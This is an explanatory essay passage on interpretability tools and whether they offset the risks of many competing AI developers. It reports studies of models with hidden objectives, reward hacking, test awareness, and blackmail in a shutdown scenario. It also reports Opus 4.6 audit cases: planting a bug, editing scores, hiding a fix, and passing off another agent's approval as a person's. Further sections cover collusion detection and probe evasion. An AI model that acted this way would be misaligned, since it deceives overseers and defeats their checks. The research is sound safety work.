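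Sparse autoencoders can find concepts in a model without labelled examples. A model fits more concepts than it has neurons, its basic units, by spreading each concept over a combination of them, so most neurons respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. A pattern that stands for a recognisable concept is called a feature. Anthropic has found features for ideas as specific as music that expresses discontent, and has found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

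Finding a feature doesn't prove that the model uses it. Researchers can test this by steering, which means strengthening or weakening the feature and observing how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge, even in unrelated conversations.

Circuit tracing follows how features activate one another as a model produces an answer. In Amodei's example, a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". The model therefore works out the state first, rather than just repeating a city that often appears near "Dallas" in text. When Amodei wrote, researchers had found only a few circuits by hand, out of the millions he expected a model to contain.

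### Do sparse autoencoders find useful features?

For a while, sparse autoencoders looked like the most promising of these methods. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, a small open-weight model. A probe that used only a few meaningful features should not depend on accidental quirks in its training examples, so it should work better on unfamiliar requests.

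Researchers trained probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test requests included harmful ones with new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, and harmless ones that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't learn the training examples. With about 20 features, a probe did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

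The autoencoders did help the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, including whether they ended in brackets. The researchers fixed this before comparing the probes, and the fix may have helped the linear probes. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could spot such flaws about as well.

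Autoencoders are hard to judge partly because nobody knows which concepts a real model contains. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by creating artificial data from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

After their experiments, Smith and colleagues gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had come to favour probes, which he called "really simple, really boring". The comparison is a little unfair to autoencoders, because researchers have plenty of labelled harmful requests to train a probe on but no labelled examples of a kind of deception that nobody has seen yet. An autoencoder could still find something they hadn't thought to look for, though it might easily miss it.

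### From a question about spiders to an explanation

A newer method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), puts some of a model's internal activity directly into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used it mainly on Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

Let h be the list of numbers for one token at some layer. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change to h would change the last layer's activity, both for that token and for later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. This average, J, converts activity at the earlier layer into its typical effect at the last one. The model's own final step, U, then turns that effect into a score for each word:

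word scores = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

Norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The top words are the ones that this activity would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later. Because of the averaging, the lens can detect a concept that the model could talk about but isn't about to mention.

One test sentence was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Sonnet 4.5 completed with "8". At the middle layers, the lens gave the word "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. This suggested that the model first identified the animal and then recalled how many legs it has.

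To test this explanation, the researchers measured how strongly the patterns for "spider" and "ant" were present in the model's activity, swapped the two amounts, and changed nothing else. The model then answered "6", which is right for an ant.

That could be misleading if the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the pattern for "8", because swapping the animals would then change the answer directly. So the researchers also tried swapping the answers at different layers. Across many such questions, swapping the intermediate step, such as the animal, took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, as you'd expect if the model worked out that step first.

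On 50 questions of this kind, the exchange produced the matching answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. A weakness of the lens may partly explain the failures, since related exchanges failed mostly when the lens had found only a weak trace of the original concept. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can try the method without Anthropic's permission.

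### What the lens doesn't pick up

The patterns that the lens can translate into words account for at most 10% of the variation in a model's activity. They matter a lot for deliberate reasoning, but a model can do many other things without them.

In one experiment, a model read a passage in Spanish while researchers swapped its internal patterns for "Spanish" and "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the information it used to do that was outside those patterns.

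The lens might also miss some deception. A model that had to plan a lie would probably use the kind of reasoning the lens can pick up, but one that had lied successfully thousands of times in training might lie as automatically as it writes Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The lens also works only with single tokens, so it can miss an idea that takes several words to express.

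### Looking for a hidden goal

Researchers can test whether these methods find misalignment by deliberately training a misaligned model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, had certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate and answers that recommended bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and hide that it was doing so.

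Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its internal activity and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. This is good evidence that inspectors need more access than a customer has, but weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data for clues. Amodei says only some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools.

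Gurnee and colleagues later tried the J-lens on this model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a version without the hidden goal. However, the researchers already knew about the goal and counted those two words. A team that didn't know would have seen them in a list with "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and might have overlooked them.

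The researchers also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Its developers had trained it on documents describing ways to cheat, rewarded it in real programming exercises, and then given it safety training. On 40 ordinary programming requests, the researchers made the model begin its answer with "I" and looked for words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly". The cheating model showed many of these words, even when a user asked for a function to check credit-card numbers, while an untampered model showed almost none.

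But most of the signal was already there once the model had been trained on the documents, before it was rewarded for cheating. The lens may therefore have partly detected what the model had learned about, not only what it intended to do. Safety training weakened the signal without removing it, and the model still misbehaved on some programming tasks. On requests unrelated to programming, the lens found no sign of a problem.

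### When a model knows that it's being tested

Interpretability has probably been most useful so far in fixing tests that models had learned to recognise. After Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment, an Anthropic team steered it by subtracting the pattern of activity associated with being in a test. The model then behaved badly about 8% of the time. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better here than more complicated methods.

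In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could read a company's emails. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read them, the J-lens picked up the words "leverage" and "blackmail", then "survival" and "shutdown". It also picked up "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model was treating the scenario as possibly made up.

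The researchers ran six versions of the test 30 times each. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of runs it wrote that the situation was a test. When they removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

This is direct evidence that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. Most of it didn't, since the model still refused in the other 167 runs, often because it thought blackmail was wrong whatever the consequences for itself. The 7% isn't an estimate of how often the model would blackmail somebody in real life, because a model that can no longer think "this is fake" is in an unusual state and might also be less able to doubt a suspicious email.

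### Evidence from developers' own audits

Anthropic audits its models before release and publishes results in reports called system cards. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to several cases from its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026.

| What Opus 4.6 did | Words the lens picked up |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug in a program and decided to plant one | "panic" as it changed course, then "fake" |
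| Edited a file of scores instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one and told nobody | "hiding", "secret" |
| Got another AI agent to approve its action and presented this as a person's approval | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

In these cases, the auditors could already see what the model had done. The lens gave them evidence about whether it was an honest mistake, which affects what needs fixing. A model that edits the wrong file out of confusion needs better skills, but better skills wouldn't fix one whose internal activity contains "manipulation" as it types the numbers.

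The words that the lens picks up still need interpreting, because the same word can mean that a model is deceiving somebody or that somebody is deceiving the model. In a case from the Opus 4.5 system card, an auditor gave that model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The lens picked up "fake", "fraud" and "injection" (a term for text planted to manipulate an AI system), and the model had correctly decided that the search results were fake. In the blackmail test, "fake" referred to the whole situation, and when Opus 4.6 planted a bug, it referred to the model's own work. An automatic alarm that went off at every "fake" would therefore also flag models that had correctly spotted a deception.

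Methods that produce whole sentences might explain more, but they might also be wrong. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical post on the EA Forum, warns that a system asked to describe a model's activity can hallucinate thoughts the model never had. Researchers can check a single word by swapping its pattern for another and seeing what changes, as they did with the spider, but checking every claim in a paragraph this way is much harder.

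### Can interpretability rule out deception?

Amodei hopes interpretability will become something like an MRI scan for AI, with a high chance of finding many kinds of problem, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Nanda used to think interpretability offered a realistic way to make powerful systems highly reliable, which he suggests might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He now doubts that any current method, whether it looks at a model's behaviour or its internals, will achieve this for superintelligence.

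Nanda gives several reasons. Most neurons respond to a jumble of concepts, and even the best tools for separating them make errors. He also doubts that anyone can be very confident about how such a complex system will behave in situations that nobody can predict. Even if researchers can find signs of deception, it's extremely hard to prove that there is none, because a search that finds nothing may have missed something. Nanda asks how much of a model researchers would need to understand before they could be sure, and whether even 99.99% would be enough.

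A commenter on his essay suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could get around this problem by running only that part and leaving out the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Another replied that the best explanations so far accounted for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. Researchers could also misunderstand the part they keep. For example, they might think a feature represents politeness when it actually represents "people who can switch me off".

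Interpretability evidence is also harder to rely on because training can change it. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on good answers to that question. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and the lens began to pick up words such as "ethical" and "honest". Removing those patterns undid most of the improvement, so they had helped to produce it. But this also means a developer can change what the lens finds by training a model to talk differently. If a company kept retraining a model until the lens found nothing worrying, it might end up with a model that hides its goals better. In *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* (2023), Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, advises developers to use interpretability to check models but never to train against the results.

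Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing, but as one of many imperfect checks that developers should combine, because a model that fools one may not fool the others. Besides looking inside a model, they could put the same question to several copies that can't communicate and compare the answers, or test whether the model takes a fake opportunity to do something terrible. This seems to be the right approach for systems that are dangerous but not yet superintelligent, since each extra check makes deception more likely to be caught. It offers much less protection against a system that understands all the checks better than the people who designed them.

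### Should researchers aim for complete understanding?

These difficulties have changed what some researchers work on. Nanda's team used to aim for a complete account of how a model works, which now seems "far out of reach" to them. They spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by making them reconstruct the model's activity more accurately, and later realised that they didn't know how much a given improvement mattered. They now choose a practical task that should show whether they are making progress, such as stopping a model from behaving differently in tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first and inventing new ones only if those fail.

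One commenter objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The commenter worried that safety researchers were settling for small improvements and had stopped trying to solve alignment. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which can reduce the risk a lot without solving alignment.

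The evidence so far mostly supports Nanda's team, because simple probes and steering have produced the clearest practical results. But the J-lens came out of research into how models organise their reasoning, and it also proved useful for audits. Researchers might not have found it if the field had funded only work with an immediate use.

### Will the tools arrive in time?

Amodei wrote in 2025 that he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He also thought that AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The J-lens is progress towards that goal, but its inventors don't claim it can detect all misaligned reasoning, and they have shown it working on only a limited set of cases.

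Even some optimists think interpretability tools will probably be late. In his essay, Hatfield-Dodds listed interpretability among his reasons for hope and said it was going much better than he had expected. In the comments, he gave a 0 to 40% chance that the tools would be good enough to prevent a catastrophe by the time people really need them. He also guessed that researchers would have at most two years, and possibly only seconds, to work directly on the deadliest problems.

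Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, supports interpretability research but is more pessimistic. He worries that understanding will come too late and that it could help developers build more capable systems. For example, a company that learned how its model plans could use that knowledge to build a better planner, and would have a commercial reason to do so. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a business advantage, especially in industries where customers need an explanation for each decision.

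AI systems could speed up interpretability research too. Nanda makes an exception in his forecast for AI doing the equivalent of thousands of years of work by brilliant researchers, and says he can't predict what would happen then. But people would have to trust the systems doing the research, which might be the ones they needed to inspect.

To gain time, Amodei proposes restricting exports of advanced chips to China, so that the US could use part of its lead to work on interpretability. He thinks a lead of one or two years might be enough to get a working "MRI" before AI becomes extremely powerful, and that neither country could slow down if they were level.

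## How far does interpretability offset the risks of having many developers?

Better interpretability tools would help even if there were only one developer. They offset the risks of having many only if they change how developers compete or how their AI systems interact. They could do this by reducing the resources alignment requires, by spreading from one developer to the rest, by letting a developer show rivals or inspectors that its system is safe, and by helping inspectors find AI systems that collude or have hidden loyalties.

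### Cheaper alignment in a race between two developers

A made-up example shows how much the size of the alignment tax could matter. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If the winner has cut corners, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which destroys the prize and costs each developer 100. A careful winner never causes a disaster. Two equally careful developers each win half the time, but a careful developer facing a careless one wins with probability 0.5 − t, where t is the alignment tax, measured as a lost chance of winning.

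If both are careful, each can expect 50. If both are careless, each can expect 40 from the prize (half of an 80% chance of 100) and a loss of 20 from a possible disaster, which comes to 20. If only one is careful, their expected payoffs are:

careful developer = 100 × (0.5 − t) − 20 × (0.5 + t) = 40 − 120t

careless developer = (80 − 20) × (0.5 + t) = 30 + 60t

The table shows what a developer can expect in each situation.

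| Alignment tax (t) | Careful, careful rival | Careless, careful rival | Careful, careless rival | Careless, careless rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50 | 54 | −8 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 45 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 36 | 28 | 20 |

When the tax is 0.4, each developer does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so both end up with 20 instead of 50. When it is 0.1, each does better by being careful, so they don't need an agreement. When it is 0.25, each developer should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too.

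The tax therefore doesn't have to disappear for developers to be careful. In this example, if t is below about 0.17, developers are careful even if they don't trust each other. Between about 0.17 and 0.33, whether they are careful can depend on trust. Above that, a developer gains by cutting corners even if it is certain that its rival will behave well.

Interpretability could reduce the extra time and compute that alignment takes if it let a developer find the cause of a fault and fix it directly, instead of retraining and retesting the model. Probes also take little compute to run. But there is little evidence that interpretability makes careful developers much faster. Google DeepMind's probes were very good at spotting harmful requests, but that is only a small part of alignment, and a thorough audit of a model's internals adds work before release.

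Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. There is no danger until the more advanced firm passes the threshold. After that, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. In the simplest version, where the risk above the threshold is constant, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing together if:

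yearly risk of disaster ≥ (1 − g) × yearly growth in profits when both race

Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20% a year when they race. If safety advances at half their top speed, they are better off slowing down to match it when the yearly risk is at least 10%. If safety advances at 90% of their top speed, a yearly risk of 2% is enough, because they give up little profit growth by waiting for safety.

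Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. If one firm expects the other to race anyway, slowing down costs it profits and doesn't remove the danger. So firms might still race even if better interpretability meant that slowing down cost them little profit.

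### Would developers spend the savings on speed?

Robert Trager and colleagues modeled what happens after a safety breakthrough that every developer knows about. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents an interactive version of the model, deployed systems could end up just as risky as before. Suppose a breakthrough cuts a system's chance of causing a disaster from 10% to 5%. Its developer could release the safer system, or it could build a more powerful one that brings the risk back up to 10%. A developer that releases the safer system falls behind if its rival builds the more powerful one.

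Economists call this risk compensation. Drivers who wear seat belts may drive a little faster but usually keep some of the extra safety, whereas competition between developers can eliminate all the safety gained from interpretability.

This happens only if developers can turn safety into performance. In Trager and colleagues' model, performance becomes prohibitively expensive to increase beyond a certain level. Developers that don't care about safety may already be at that level, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. Developers that have been holding back have more room to increase performance. Counterintuitively, small improvements may therefore help most when developers are reckless. A large enough improvement helps in either case, because developers eventually reach that level.

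In the model, a safety improvement can also increase the total risk, as it sometimes does in Stafford and colleagues' model. But Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because it happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The more realistic worry is that developers will use up the benefit of interpretability.

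Interpretability also differs from a seat belt because it can show people that they are in more danger than they thought. In the earlier example of two developers with an alignment tax of 0.4, if an inspection revealed that a careless winner would cause a disaster 40% of the time, not 20%, cutting corners against a careful rival would be worth 18 instead of 54, so two careful developers would both want to stay careful. But an inspection could also show that a system is less dangerous than its developer feared, which might encourage racing.

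Interpretability research could also make AI more capable, as Soares worries. Suppose capabilities advance by 10 units a year and safety by 5, so the gap between them grows by 5 a year. If a discovery speeds up both by 20%, the gap grows by 6 a year. Safety would have to speed up by 40% to keep that growth at 5.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly concludes that cheaper computing power can improve or reduce safety, depending on whether safety or performance benefits more from it. Researchers could try to publish only the discoveries that mainly help with safety, but they may not know in advance which ones those are.

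### Can developers share their tools?

An interpretability method that works only on its inventor's models does little to reduce the risk from other developers. Developers could share a finished tool, such as a probe or a dictionary of features, or just the instructions for making one. A finished tool will work on another company's model only if the two models represent concepts in much the same way. Sharing instructions requires less similarity, because each developer can build a version for its own model.

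There is better evidence that methods for building interpretability tools transfer between models. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used the same general method to build detectors for four open-weight models, and the best detector for each model was almost perfect on an unfamiliar task. The J-lens also works on both an open model and Anthropic's.

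It is less clear whether different models learn the same features. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tries to measure how similar their features are, and *SharedSAE* (2026) proposes a single dictionary of features for several models. If a shared dictionary worked well, researchers could identify the feature for deception once and look for it in every company's models.

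The subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility", means that autoencoders can work equally well without finding the same features. That paper and *SharedSAE* both cite earlier research showing that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If so, a mismatch between two companies' dictionaries may reflect differences between the autoencoders more than differences between the models. The dictionaries could also contain the same information divided up differently, as two languages can do with colours.

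For now, each developer will probably have to build and check its own tools, which costs more than downloading them. Having every developer use the same method also has a drawback, because a kind of deception that the method can't detect could get past all of them at once.

Some developers may not use interpretability tools. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of building an aligned system, and a tool would let them find and fix half of the misaligned ones. If nobody uses it, there is a 35% chance that all ten systems are aligned. If everyone does, the chance rises to 60%. If only the five most careful developers use it, the chance is 46%.

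The developers that most need interpretability tools may be the least willing to spend time on them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so one player's carelessness could spread to the other. The participants had much less to lose than a company does, but a company about to run out of money may feel the same temptation.

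One response is to make the tools free and help the careless developers use them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that it is often better to subsidise the less safety-conscious developer, because a careful rival won't compromise on safety as much to compete. But if one developer is much more careful than the others, subsidising that developer can be better, depending on how the risks from different developers combine. Free tools also can't help with a developer that doesn't want to find problems, so governments would have to require it to look for them.

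### Showing a rival that a system is safe

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes his answer, "I think so", and Amodei agreeing. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement to pause would be very hard to get. If they meant it, they are in the same position as the two developers in the example when the alignment tax is 0.25, where each would be careful if it could trust the other to be careful too.

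An interpretability tool could prevent a race between developers even if it fell far short of ruling out deception. Suppose each developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is careful. If an inspection always clears careful developers and catches half of the careless ones, a rival that passes has a 67% chance of being careful, which is just enough to make it worthwhile for the other developer to be careful too.

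When the tax is 0.4, a single inspection isn't enough, because a developer gains by cutting corners even against a rival it knows is careful. Continuous inspections might still work, because the rival could notice and start cutting corners too, which would leave the first developer with 20 instead of the 50 it gets when both are careful. But the first developer might win before the rival noticed.

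In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome depends largely on how quickly two firms detect each other's decisions. Each firm can permanently stop developing its technology, and each knows how dangerous going further would be. If they see each other's decisions immediately, both stop by a certain point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. If they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, they may both keep going until there is a disaster.

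Somewhat faster detection can make the outcome worse. A firm that can soon find out whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for confirmation before stopping itself. When the firms only moderately trust each other to be rational, this preference for waiting can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium. An annual inspection might therefore encourage developers to wait for one another, while constant monitoring could help them stop together.

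Inspectors also need to see systems that a company hasn't released. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing is harder to sustain if a firm's capabilities stay hidden for a while, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Interpretability can't solve this alone, because an inspector could examine a model's internals perfectly and still not know about a more powerful model in another data centre.

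A developer can let outsiders inspect a closed model's internal activity without publishing its parameters. That access may be necessary, since in Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective, the one team that failed could only exchange messages with the model. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could run the tests inside the company and tell rivals only the results. The rivals would have to trust the evaluators, and the developer would have to trust the evaluators not to leak its secrets.

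A dishonest developer might show evaluators one model and deploy another. To prevent this, the evaluators could record a digital fingerprint of the parameters they inspected and check it against the system in use. It would be harder to stop the developer from training its model to pass the inspection. Evaluators could keep some of their methods secret, but then other developers couldn't use those methods to improve their own systems.

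Theory also suggests that no inspection method will work for every system. Saklakov notes that finding the best plan for an agent with incomplete information is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking a powerful AI's incentives could be at least as hard. This is a good reason not to expect a general proof of safety, but it gives little indication of how hard it is to find good evidence about a particular system. In the example, a developer only needs to be more than two-thirds sure.

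### Looking for collusion

Inspectors could also use interpretability on groups of AI agents. Rose and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of agents in committee discussions, where some had secret instructions to collude. They combined the probes' scores for all the agents in a group and tested the resulting detectors on other tasks. In one, agents playing blackjack hid signals in their public messages to help one another count cards.

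Each detector's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen colluding group above a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the blackjack task, the best detector for each of the four models scored between 0.99 and 1. Given a few examples, a Claude Sonnet model that read the agents' messages caught only 11 of 20 colluding groups.

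The detectors transferred less well to situations where agents colluded without being instructed to. In one of these situations, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 cases, so inspectors couldn't have relied on reading the messages either.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) offers a likely explanation for the weaker results. In the original committee discussions, every colluder had secret instructions to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore get a high score by detecting the instructions, even if it couldn't tell whether an agent had decided to follow them.

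To test this, they ran 2,500 committee discussions between copies of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. In some discussions, agents received instructions to collude but refused. A probe trained in the original way couldn't distinguish the colluders from the refusers, with a score of 0.46. Another type of detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

A new probe trained on examples that included refusers separated the two groups perfectly, but it relied mostly on the secret instructions. When Mohsin and Rahman removed those instructions and the private messages and had the model process the same public messages again, the probe's score fell to 0.61. In similar tests on code reviews and on two larger models, the score fell to between about 0.75 and 0.80.

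They also gave agents the same instructions and let them choose whether to collude; 1,802 did and 560 refused. A probe trained on these choices scored 0.73 at telling colluders from refusers after the researchers removed the instructions, which suggests that the model's activity contains some information about the decision. When they set the alarm to go off for only 1% of honest groups, the probe caught 45% of collusion attempts before the committee voted.

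The probe could help inspectors decide what to investigate, but it wouldn't prove guilt. If 10 groups out of 10,000 were colluding, it would catch four or five of them and raise about 100 false alarms. Inspectors might be able to check every alarm, but if a company automatically shut down every group the probe flagged, nearly all of those groups would be honest.

Reading the agents' public messages was much less effective. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for their preferred option before the vote. Even a detector given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts. Such detectors had looked better in earlier tests because those tests included the vote itself, and successful colluders vote for their preferred option by definition.

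All the agents in these discussions were copies of one model under one group's control. Inspecting agents from rival companies would be harder, because each company would have to give inspectors access to its model's activity at the same time, and the inspectors would need a way to compare scores from different models. Agents from different companies could also pass messages through a service that none of the companies monitors.

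### Looking for hidden loyalties

In the most encouraging result from *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, probes separated honest agents from agents that had been trained to pursue the colluders' aim but given no instructions to do so. The probes scored 0.995, even when limited to messages from before any colluder had publicly argued for the target. The researchers had published their plan for this test in advance, so they couldn't choose a measure of success after seeing the results.

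This is relevant to AI-enabled coups, where a company's executives might secretly make a model loyal to themselves. It also shows that a probe built for a model can still work after someone fine-tunes the model for a new purpose. Inspectors might therefore check many modified versions of a popular open-weight model without building a new probe for each.

But the hidden goal closely resembled what the probes had learned to detect, and the researchers had trained it into the agents using replies from earlier colluders. The probes may have partly detected some other effect of that training. A real conspirator could choose a loyalty that inspectors had no examples of, such as obeying a particular general only in a constitutional crisis.

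A model might also learn to evade the probes. Mohsin and Rahman cite Haralambiev (2026), in which a model that had learned to believe in its harmful goal could escape detection. They also cite Das and colleagues (2026), who warned colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. The probe still ranked the agents almost as well, but it detected fewer of them at a fixed alarm level. Inspectors would need to keep testing their probes against agents that are trying to evade them.

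### What if AI systems can read one another?

If interpretability makes AI systems easier for people to understand, it could also help the systems understand one another. They might use that understanding to keep promises to people, or to make deals with one another against people.

Game theorists have studied a simple version of this problem, in which players submit computer programs that read each other's code before making a choice. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a program equilibrium, where no player can do better by submitting a different program. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes his solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who switches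 to a program that always defects gets 1 instead of 3, because the programs no longer match and the other one defects too.

This way of cooperating is fragile, since an extra space in the code could stop two programs that behave identically from cooperating. Critch and colleagues therefore study programs that try to prove what the other will do. A suspicious program defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate, while a trusting one cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Surprisingly, if the programs can search through long enough proofs, two suspicious ones cooperate with each other and two trusting ones defect.

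This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if you can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, you can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both suspicious programs will cooperate. If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists, and both programs cooperate. For the trusting programs, the same reasoning applies to the statement that both will defect.

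Developers therefore can't assume that AI systems whose rules look cooperative will cooperate once they understand each other. But these programs are far simpler than a language model and depend on exact proofs that nobody can produce for today's models.

Language models can already read short programs of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time even when the researchers hid names that could give away the answer.

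Agents based on the open-weight model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other. After each match of ten rounds, each agent could read its opponent's program and rewrite its own. Some agents were told to avoid deception, some to use it where it helped, and others just to get the highest score. Cooperative, exploitative and deceptive strategies all appeared. Only the agents allowed to deceive used feints, but they didn't do much better than their opponents, which suggests that readable code may make deception less useful.

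Transparency could prevent wars between AI systems, but it could also help them collude. If the systems understood each other's internals much better than people did, they could make deals that people couldn't check. People would be safest if the systems made their deals through programs that inspectors could also read.

Stopping interpretability research probably wouldn't prevent this. Highly capable AI systems could learn to read each other without human help, and people would then understand them even less. But a developer might reasonably keep interpretability tools away from its agents until it needs the agents to help with an inspection.

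### Which risks does interpretability reduce?

Interpretability helps much less when AI systems are already doing what their owners want. In the fishing lake example, an inspection would correctly show that each system was serving its company, and the companies would still catch too many fish. If a malicious person owns an obedient AI, inspecting its internals may reveal only obedience. A developer that runs the model on its own computers could use probes to spot harmful requests, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the probes.

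In the Production Web, interpretability might help if it let boards check their AI chief executives faster. Critch accepts that boards would be less tempted to give up oversight if alignment were easier. But faster checks wouldn't help a board that had already lost the power to overrule its AI.

| Risk | Does interpretability help? | How it could help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misaligned system causes a disaster | Partly, if careless developers use it too | Developers share methods and fix the faults they find | Researchers have found deliberately planted goals, but can't rule out deception |
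| One malicious owner causes a disaster | Very little | Developers spot harmful requests to models they host | Probes detect harmful requests well, but owners of open-weight models can avoid them |
| Developers race and cut corners | Possibly | Alignment becomes cheaper, and inspections build trust | Mostly theory: Fudenberg and Koh find that safety progress favours pacing, while Modeling Cooperation warns that developers may spend the gains on performance |
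| Obedient systems produce a result nobody wants | Very little | Owners can check their systems more quickly | Argument only, and the owners would still need to agree with one another |
| AI systems collude | Partly | Inspectors monitor the internal activity of whole groups | Rose and colleagues detect instructed collusion well, but Mohsin and Rahman show that probes mostly detect the instructions |
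| AI systems fight | Possibly, but it could also help them collude | Systems can check that each other's promises are binding | Theory from Critch and colleagues, and experiments with short programs by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner |
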